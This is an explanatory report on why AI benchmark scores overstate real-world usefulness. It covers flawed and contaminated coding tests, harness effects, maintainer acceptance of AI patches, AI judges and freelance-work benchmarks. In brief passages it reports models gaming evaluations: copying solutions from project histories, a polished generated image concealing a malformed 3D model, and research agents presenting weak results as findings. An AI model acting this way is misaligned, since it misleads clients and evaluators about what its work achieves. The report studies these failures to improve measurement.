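Hidden tests are only useful if they are good tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the existing code, and must write a fix that passes all the tests. OpenAI released this set in 2024 after engineers removed faulty problems from an older version. Brand and Denain of Epoch estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that only 5–10% of the remaining problems were faulty.

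That figure now looks too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Another problem's description covered one bug, but its tests checked fixes for three.

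These flaws push scores down. Tests can also check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes, which pushes scores up. Let *q* be the share of a model's solutions that are correct, *r* the chance that a correct solution fails the tests and *w* the chance that a wrong one passes. Then

score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)w

Suppose r = 15% and w = 10%. A strong model with q = 70% scores 62.5%, which is too low, and a weak one with q = 30% scores 32.5%, which is too high. The real difference of 40 points shows up as 30. Bad tests can therefore hide some progress even when their average effect is close to zero.

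Contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test problems or their solutions, makes this worse. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it remembered a parameter from a later version of the software, which the tests required but the description left out. Such knowledge lowers *r* in the formula. If *r* falls from 15% to 5%, the strong model gains seven points without getting any better at programming.

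The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% in September. If Vals AI used all 500 problems with unchanged tests, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have guessed some of the unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, but memorization is the likely explanation for others.

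OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, where the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, and in July 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least about ten points of the 80.3% come from broken tasks. Engineers judged weak tests to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

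Neither audit shows what the corrected scores would be. Even with fixed tests, we wouldn't know whether a project would want the code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined that question by asking maintainers.

### The same model in two harnesses

Changing the harness can affect a score more than any of this. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on the puzzle benchmark in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they save. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

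| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the two kinds of score differ by 36 to 81 points, so adding a fixed amount can't convert one into the other. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

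OpenAI had already argued for the better harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed histories. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use both settings. Customers get the model with the product's harness, so a test without that harness doesn't measure what they use. This argument seems right for measuring the size of the gap on a given day, since the acceptance rate will also be measured on the finished product.

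Comparisons over time can mislead when the harness changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports (including its own) compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. That suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score, which is better than choosing one.

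Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own harness, and it may come from different games than the official score. If the figure is correct, a weaker model with a suitable harness can match Astra, and much of the apparent progress on the puzzles could have been made without a new model.

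Harness effects on coding tests are usually smaller, but still large enough to distort a trend. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in Epoch's harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. In later Epoch tests covered by The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. By comparison, the best published score had risen only six points in the half-year before OpenAI's audit.

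A product's harness doesn't always outperform a simpler one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product beat METR's own simpler harnesses with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Other parts of the setup also affect scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, Anthropic found a six-point difference between the most and least generous hardware settings. On OWE-Bench's aircraft task, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when the researchers said it had eight hours instead of four, even though most of its eight-hour runs finished within four.

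A major harness upgrade in February 2026 significantly raised scores on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch re-evaluated key models and now leaves the older results off its default chart. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, should be compared with the same care when its harness changes.

### Is the drop shrinking?

SWE-rebench, run by the AI company Nebius, is a good place to look for a trend. It regularly collects new problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that models can't have trained on them. Subtracting a model's SWE-rebench score from its SWE-bench Verified score gives a rough estimate of how far its score drops. The Verified scores below come from Live in the Future (2026), the January SWE-rebench scores from AI-Radar, and the February ones from SWE-rebench (2026).

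| Model | Verified | New tasks, January | New tasks, February | Drop, January | Drop, February |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 51.7% | 65.3% | 29.1 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 29.0 | 15.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% | 40.6 | 25.6 |

The drop nearly halved in a month for the first two models, but the models were the same in both months, so progress in AI can't be the reason. In February, SWE-rebench removed its limit of 80 steps per task and began to supply the function names that some tests require. Results from before and after these changes are therefore not directly comparable.

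Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, offers a rough check because it uses its own harness. With Opus 4.6, its score rose only from 52.9% to 58.4%, while the same model gained 13.6 points in SWE-rebench's harness. That suggests the new harness accounts for a good part of the improvement, but the batches had only 48 and 57 tasks, too few to be sure. The choice of tasks alone gives each score a standard error of about seven points. Gemini 3 Pro scored 56.5% in December and, according to Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, 46.7% a month later.

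The record therefore doesn't show whether the drop is shrinking, but the old benchmark does miss differences between models. MiniMax M2.5 and Opus 4.6 were less than a point apart on Verified, but Opus led by 11 to 12 points on new tasks in both months.

Larger batches of tasks should make the gap estimate more precise. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* describes 110 new tasks for March to May 2026, which would bring the standard error below five points. But calculating the gap also requires Verified scores, and these are becoming less available because OpenAI has stopped reporting them and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Old SWE-rebench tasks could replace Verified. Andriushchenko (2026) published 860 of them, sorted by month, in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*.

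New tasks may simply be harder than old ones, so the comparison needs a second model. Let A be a new model that could have trained on the old tasks, and B an older model that came out before either set:

excess drop = (A_old − A_new) − (B_old − B_new)

If model A scores 75% on the old tasks and 60% on the new ones, while model B scores 50% and 42%, the new tasks are probably harder, since both scores fell. But A fell 7 points more than B (15 − 8), and contamination is a likely cause of that extra drop. Repeating this comparison for each new flagship model, with the same harness, would show how the extra drop changes over time, which existing results do not.

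## How often do people accept work that passed an automatic test?

Even a sound hidden test checks only what its designers thought to check. A more direct way to measure the gap is to compare the automatic grader's result on a piece of work with the judgment of the person who would have to use that work. Both apply to the same output, so harder tasks or a different harness can't explain the difference.

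Most of this evidence comes from open-source software. A contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and one of the project's maintainers merges it into the code, asks for changes, or closes it.

### METR's maintainer study

In METR's March 2026 study, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for problems from SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models, released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5). METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

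Reviewers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had merged in real life. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore reports

adjusted acceptance = acceptance rate / 0.68

so a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply an average automatic score of about 58%, a raw acceptance rate of 23% and an adjusted rate of 33%. A patch that passed the tests therefore had a 39% chance of acceptance, or 58% after the adjustment.

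The evidence for the gap is strong. It appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The baseline is less certain, because it comes from 47 patches and has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%, which METR's standard error ignores. But even a baseline of 55% would leave a gap of about 16 points. The gap also doesn't seem to come merely from maintainers rejecting patches over minor flaws. They rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and when METR counted any rating above 80% as a success, the gap was about the same.

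METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review failing patches for 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. The true rate of such errors could still be as high as 19%, and OpenAI found many faulty tests in the benchmark, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller than METR's figure.

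METR's study measures how often maintainers accept an agent's first draft. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The study counts a draft that needs one round of comments as a rejection, even though it is much more useful than one the maintainer has to throw away. Many of the rejections concerned style or project conventions, and METR expects that better prompting could fix a lot of these. It doesn't claim to have found a limit to what agents can do.

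The review also differed from ordinary practice. The maintainers worked on old problems without their usual automatic checks. METR told them to ignore missing tests and removed the agents' leftover debugging files by hand, both of which favoured the AI patches.

Larger changes may be accepted less often. In an earlier exercise, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's staff found none of the patches they reviewed ready to merge.

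### Is acceptance rising more slowly?

Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, which would suggest a widening gap, but the standard error is 5.5, so the 95% interval of about −1 to 20 includes zero. When METR kept only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. This restriction removed only GPT-5, whose patches passed the tests about as often as its rivals' but had noticeably worse code quality.

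The estimate of the average gap uses all the reviews, but the trend line has only five points, one for each model. The trend also varies by project. In Sphinx and pytest, acceptance fell more than 20 points further behind the automatic score each year, while in scikit-learn it rose 12 points a year faster than the automatic score (with a standard error of 10).

Whether the gap is widening also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. METR's figures imply that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18. Those yearly gains are 49% of the average score (58%) and 55% of the average acceptance rate (33%). The difference therefore widened, but the ratio of acceptance to score stayed about the same or rose slightly, so a patch that passed the tests was no less likely to be accepted if it came from a newer model.

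### The lag in months

METR also turned both verdicts into 50% time horizons, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each problem takes a person. One can express the distance between the two horizons in doublings:

lag in doublings = log₂(automatic horizon / maintainer horizon)

| Model | Automatic grader | Maintainers | Lag in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 1.0 |
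| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 2.6 |

If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, Sonnet 4.5's gap of 2.6 doublings is a lag of roughly 11 to 18 months. Release dates provide a rough check that doesn't depend on the doubling time. The automatic horizon rose from 4 minutes with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 31 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so it passed 8 minutes between those dates. The maintainers' horizon reached 8 minutes with Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, 7 to 15 months later.

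These estimates are weak. The same calculation gives 4 to 7 months for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 17 to 30 months for GPT-5. METR warns that the horizons are unstable because most SWE-bench problems take people similar amounts of time, so the fitted curves extend beyond the data. METR is confident only that the automatic grader greatly overstates the horizon.

### Replacing the reviewer with written criteria

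Paying maintainers to read every patch is expensive, so researchers building newer benchmarks try to turn maintainers' demands into automatic checks. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds tests for requirements that reviewers raised in the original discussions, such as compatibility with older versions. It finds that many patches solve the problem but violate one of these requirements.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects whose maintainers wrote the conditions for merging (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero, and other patches get a weighted quality score. One task requires a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The patch failed because, although the output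 was the same, the code would break if anyone later changed where warnings go.

Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out at about 87% on the easiest 50 and 55% on the middle 50. As with other benchmarks, the overall score depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

FrontierCode isn't a true replication of METR's study, because no maintainer looks at the individual patches and an AI model judges code quality. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. The benchmark has already changed. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up solutions online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, and Epoch lists version 2.0 as a separate benchmark.

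### Can an AI judge replace a human one?

In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators decide whether an AI's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the non-profit research organisation Center for AI Safety, describes a test of an AI agent as the judge. The agent opened the AI's and the professional's work in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set the agent's strictness using four older models, so that its overall acceptance rate roughly matched that of the human evaluators, and then used it to judge two newer models.

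| Models | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overestimated how much they had improved. Between the older models and Opus 4.8, the human acceptance rate rose by 5 points, while the judge's rose by nearly 16.

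We can work out how much more lenient the judge became. Let *J* be its acceptance rate, *t* the human one and *f* the share of unacceptable work that the judge accepts. Even if the judge accepted every good project, *f* must be at least

f = (J − t) / (1 − t)

This gives an *f* of 12% for GPT-5.5 and 11% for Opus 4.8. For the older models, *f* can't have been much above 3%, since the judge accepted only about 3% of everything. The judge hadn't changed, but the newer models' bad work looked better. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, and today's agents are poor at operating 3D software.

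Any series that relies on an AI judge can have this problem. If the judge becomes more lenient as the work becomes more polished, acceptance will appear to accelerate and the gap will appear to close. Calibrating the judge once doesn't help for long. If *s* is the share of acceptable work that it accepts, the corrected rate is

acceptance = (J − f) / (s − f)

but *f* and *s* have to come from the model under test. With *s* at 100%, the old *f* of 3% turns Opus 4.8's 18.8% into 16%, still about twice the human figure. People therefore need to grade a sample of each new model's work. The AI judge can be useful for ranking models in the meantime.

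A second AI model can't catch the first one's mistakes if it makes the same ones. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) had models from two companies work out why projects had closed pull requests without merging them. According to the main model's labels, 5.3% of the unmerged pull requests written by humans were never meant for merging. After a human audit, the estimate was 28.7%. The two models had often made the same error.

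AI judges are not always too generous. Kirgis and colleagues, whose experiment is described next, had agents submit their research papers to AI reviewers. Across dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance.

### Research that no test can grade

Most work has no automatic test, and research is an extreme case. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each one to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further computing resources. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

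The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. The AI reviews identified many of the faults the authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and kept the same approach, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's harness, had a similar result.

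Two papers are too few to establish an acceptance rate. A system that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. The experiment had no human baseline like METR's, which matters because reviewers often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues note that a second committee would reject about half the papers accepted at NeurIPS. Still, scores this low from confident reviewers are hard to attribute to chance or taste. The experiment is most useful as a method that others can repeat with new unpublished papers and stronger models.

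### Merge rates on GitHub

Public code repositories provide evidence of how often maintainers accept AI-written code, on a huge scale and almost for free. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, of which maintainers merged 71.5%. That looks much better than METR's result, but the two figures measure different things.

The 71.5% merge rate depends heavily on the mix of agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, and 83% of those were merged, compared with 51% for the other four agents combined. The overall rate could therefore fall sharply if Codex's share shrank, even if no agent got worse. The rate also varies by type of work, from 84% for documentation to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. Analysts also use different denominators. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 6.9% of the same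 requests were still open, and excluding those raises the merge rate to 77%.

Even the ranking of agents changes between samples. Claude Code's merge rate was 59% in the January study, based on only 459 requests. In July, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated 84% for Claude, ahead of Codex at 74%. The models may have improved, but the repositories and the statistical method also differed.

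A bigger problem is that the person who merges the work is often the one who asked for it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of Rochester Institute of Technology studied 25,264 agent pull requests from mid-2025. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026), a single developer reviewed, corrected and merged the agent's work in 78.9% of cases. That developer chose a task that seemed suitable for an agent and may have repaired the result before merging it. METR's acceptance rate, by contrast, comes from maintainers judging patches they hadn't requested and couldn't repair.

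Barrak and colleagues show that this selection can strongly distort comparisons between agents and people. They collected 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access rights. When developers submitted an agent's work under their own names, projects merged 87.4% of it, compared with 78.9% of human requests. Within the same repository, however, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than the human rate. Developers tend to use agents in projects that merge a larger share of all requests. Human requests had a merge rate of 86.2% in repositories with such agent work, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

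Pull requests that openly came from an agent had a merge rate 10.4 percentage points lower than human ones in the same repository. Copilot's merge rate was 87% when a developer submitted its work and 70% when Copilot opened the request itself. Reviewers may be prejudiced against work they know came from AI, or developers may submit only the better results under their own names. The data can't separate these explanations. The group counted as human also includes AI work that left no trace.

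Merged work doesn't always deliver the improvement claimed for it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster and reran 30 of the merged ones. Of these, 18 met the researchers' standard for delivering the claimed improvement, three fell short of the claim, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Acceptance depended much more on the project's history with agents than on any feature of the fix's content that the researchers coded. The acceptance rate was 33% in projects that had earlier merged the smallest share of agents' other requests and 84% in those that had merged the largest.

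Rejections are hard to interpret as well. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of them. Barrak and colleagues examined unmerged agent requests by hand and found that an automatic clean-up had closed some of them after they went stale.

### When the reviewers change

Merge rates over time also depend on reviewers' standards, which are shifting. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) presents a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality AI work. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. One project in ten bans such contributions, and about a third have a policy that allows them. A ban lowers the merge rate even if the quality of the code stays the same.

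Other changes could raise the merge rate. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* (2026) reports that GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, or accept them only from collaborators. If projects use these controls to keep out the worst submissions, a larger share of the rest will be merged.

Reviewers also use AI. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports that three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use it to help check contributions, and that about a quarter have no check in place for AI-assisted code. If maintainers rely on tools that polished but faulty work can fool, human acceptance could start to show the same weakness as the AI judge.

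Including some of the same old patches in every round of review, without telling reviewers which they are, would help show whether standards have changed. If maintainers accept 68% of the old human patches one year and 55% the next, their standards have probably become stricter, and a fall in the acceptance of new AI work may not mean that the work is worse. Public merge rates have no such fixed reference, so the best available comparison is between agents and people in the same repository, over the same months and on the same kind of change.

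## How much paid work can AI complete to a professional standard?

Open-source maintainers leave a public record of what they accept, but clients for most other paid work rarely publish their judgments. To measure acceptance in design, tax or research, testers collect typical professional jobs, give them to an AI system with the necessary instructions and files, and judge the results.

The result depends heavily on how a study scores partly correct work. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each attempt ten jobs, and each job has ten requirements. A misses one requirement in every job. B does nine jobs perfectly and meets none of the requirements in the tenth. Both meet 90 of the 100 requirements, so both have a rubric score of 90%. But a client who needs every requirement met would accept nine jobs from B and none from A.

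Partial credit is useful to someone who plans to correct a draft anyway, and it shows progress long before AI gets any job fully right. Counting only acceptable work is better for someone who wants to delegate a job without checking the result, but then a spreadsheet with one wrong total counts the same as an empty file.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) counts only acceptable work. The Center for AI Safety built it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Its 240 projects include animated adverts, floor plans, 3D product models, small games and data analysis. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the finished work of the professional who did the job.

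Most of the projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, who sold samples of their past work for $41 on average. The original jobs took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. Together they cost about $144,000, an average of $600 each, though half cost $200 or less. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) excludes work that involves talking to a client or working in a team, and projects whose success takes time to show, such as improving a website's search ranking. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators can't easily judge it in a web viewer. Its projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even a 100% automation rate wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work. A disproportionate share of the projects involve pictures, video or sound, which current models handle worse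 than text, so the RLI probably understates how much paid writing and analysis these models could do.

In the original evaluation, three people compared the AI's files with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. They could spend up to 20 minutes on a project and took 11 minutes on average. The researchers had first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

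Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline work, and the researchers expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex. They also audited every project that the evaluators had accepted, which removes undeserved passes but doesn't correct wrongful rejections of good work.

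In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with two. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupt files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. The six projects Manus completed had cost clients $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of all 240.

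A measure this close to zero can't show much progress, so Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare the agents' work directly. They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess:

odds that A beats B = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

The professionals' work has a fixed rating of 1,000, compared with 509 for Manus and 411 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 98-point gap between the two agents means that evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 64% of the time, although both agents failed nearly every project. Newer models generally had higher ratings, so their work was improving in ways that the automation rate didn't measure.

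The RLI also has a measure of money saved, which its makers call autoflation. Let H be what a professional charged for a project and A the lowest cost at which any AI agent completed it acceptably, with A set to infinity if none did. Then

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the smaller of H and A) / (sum of H)

If a client has ten projects at $600 each and an agent completes one of them for $50, autoflation is $550 out of $6,000, or 9.2%. But if the nine failed attempts also cost $50 each, the client saves $100, or 1.7%, before counting the time spent finding out which project succeeded. Autoflation is therefore closer to the maximum a client could save than to the likely savings.

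### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models in July 2026. The table adds the number of projects each rate implies.

| Model | Reported | Harness | Acceptable projects | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | Its own | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Codex with critic, $50 budget | 15 | 6.25% |
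| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Claude Code with critic, $50 budget | 20 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | Claude Code with critic, $150 budget | 38 | 15.8% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, based on 218 of the 240 projects. That is 35 acceptable projects, which would have been 14.6% of all 240 if the other 22 had failed. Unless some verdicts changed, three of the 22 passed.

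The best rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months, but the models had much better working conditions in July. Each ran in its own developer's coding agent, with an added tool for operating a desktop that had more than 30 professional applications. It had up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when the job needed one. The earliest RLI runs had a limit of one hour and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

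The July runs also used a critic, a second agent that inspects each deliverable as a demanding client would. The first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

To separate the models' progress from the improved conditions, one would need to run an old model in the new set-up:

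total gain = (new model, new set-up − old model, new set-up) + (old model, new set-up − old model, old set-up)

The left bracket is the gain from the model, and the right bracket is the gain from the set-up. The July results include no such run, so neither gain can be calculated for the whole period. The best available substitute is to compare Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, which used the same harness and the same kind of critic. Fable 5 completed 18 more projects than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 completed ten more than Opus 4.6, but it is unknown how many of those ten came from the model.

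Better working conditions therefore can't explain the whole rise, but even the results on the 18 projects don't isolate the effect of the model. Fable 5 had three times the budget, though the Center for AI Safety chose the larger sum because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text, and it set both limits high enough that most projects would finish within them. A stronger model may also make better use of a critic's comments, in which case the gap between the two models would have been smaller in the old harness. One result suggests that better conditions alone don't help a weak model much. Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the RLI team had extended the time limit and installed more software.

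If every attempt had used its full budget, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 per acceptable project and Opus 4.8 $600, compared with an average of $600 for the professionals. Actual costs were lower because many attempts stopped earlier, but neither figure includes the client's time spent checking the work.

With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 15.8% is about 12% to 21%, which is clearly above 4.17%. The early agents differed from each other by only a handful of projects, which could easily be chance.

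The July results stop at Fable 5, so they leave out Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and both versions of GPT-6 Astra. These models would probably do better. The Center for AI Safety considers operating professional software one of the agents' weakest skills, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But this is a benchmark result from the model's developer, and it is disputed whether such gains carry over to paid projects.

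Fable 5 still fell short on most projects. The Center for AI Safety shows three examples of Fable 5's work (a ring, an animated advert and a bathroom redesign) and says none would pass as finished work. The ring looks convincing at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are crude.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this assumption by grouping RLI projects by how long they took the professional. The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

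This seems to be because time measures different things in different jobs. A skilled musician can transcribe a recording fairly quickly, and a person can try out a new game in an afternoon, but models can do neither well. Other work, such as some digital art and programming, takes a person hours and a model minutes. Brand and Burnham observe that many of the long projects among the public examples take so long because they involve a lot of fiddly detail. For example, a set of earbuds with five animations took 60 hours.

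METR's curve gives a meaningful time horizon only if success falls as tasks get longer. If success doesn't change with task length, the slope β is zero and no length corresponds to a 50% chance of success. If success rises with length, the formula puts the 50% horizon beyond the longest projects, which would mean that the models are bad at short jobs and good at very long ones. The Center for AI Safety therefore doesn't report a time horizon for the RLI.

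This matters when using time horizons to predict automation. By April 2026, the longest horizon was roughly 17 hours on METR's tasks, which are mostly programming. If that horizon applied equally to freelance work, the best model should have completed more than half of the projects of median length, 11.5 hours. Three months later, the best completion rate across all the freelance projects was 15.8%.

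The finding relies on hours that freelancers reported themselves, perhaps from memory. Even Fable 5 also had few successes to divide among the length groups, so a mild decline could have gone unnoticed. A decline as steep as the one METR finds in programming would have been hard to miss.

### Epoch's own work

The Epoch Automation Reports give partial credit. The October edition, by Hong and colleagues, tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model got about the same context as a new hire, along with its own workspace and Google account, but had only one attempt and no human help. That context is a more realistic starting point than an RLI brief, because part of the job is finding out what matters.

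The project grew out of Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job. In its account of that attempt, Epoch AI proposes repeating real tasks regularly to see how much better AI gets at them. The October edition is the first to include several people's work and use a common score.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%, but neither produced any acceptable work. This is partly because some rubric items are harder than others. A model can earn credit for suggesting promising research directions, then fail to turn any of them into a workable experiment. Meeting 65% of the items therefore doesn't mean completing 65% of the work, and the remaining 35% may be the work Epoch pays people to do.

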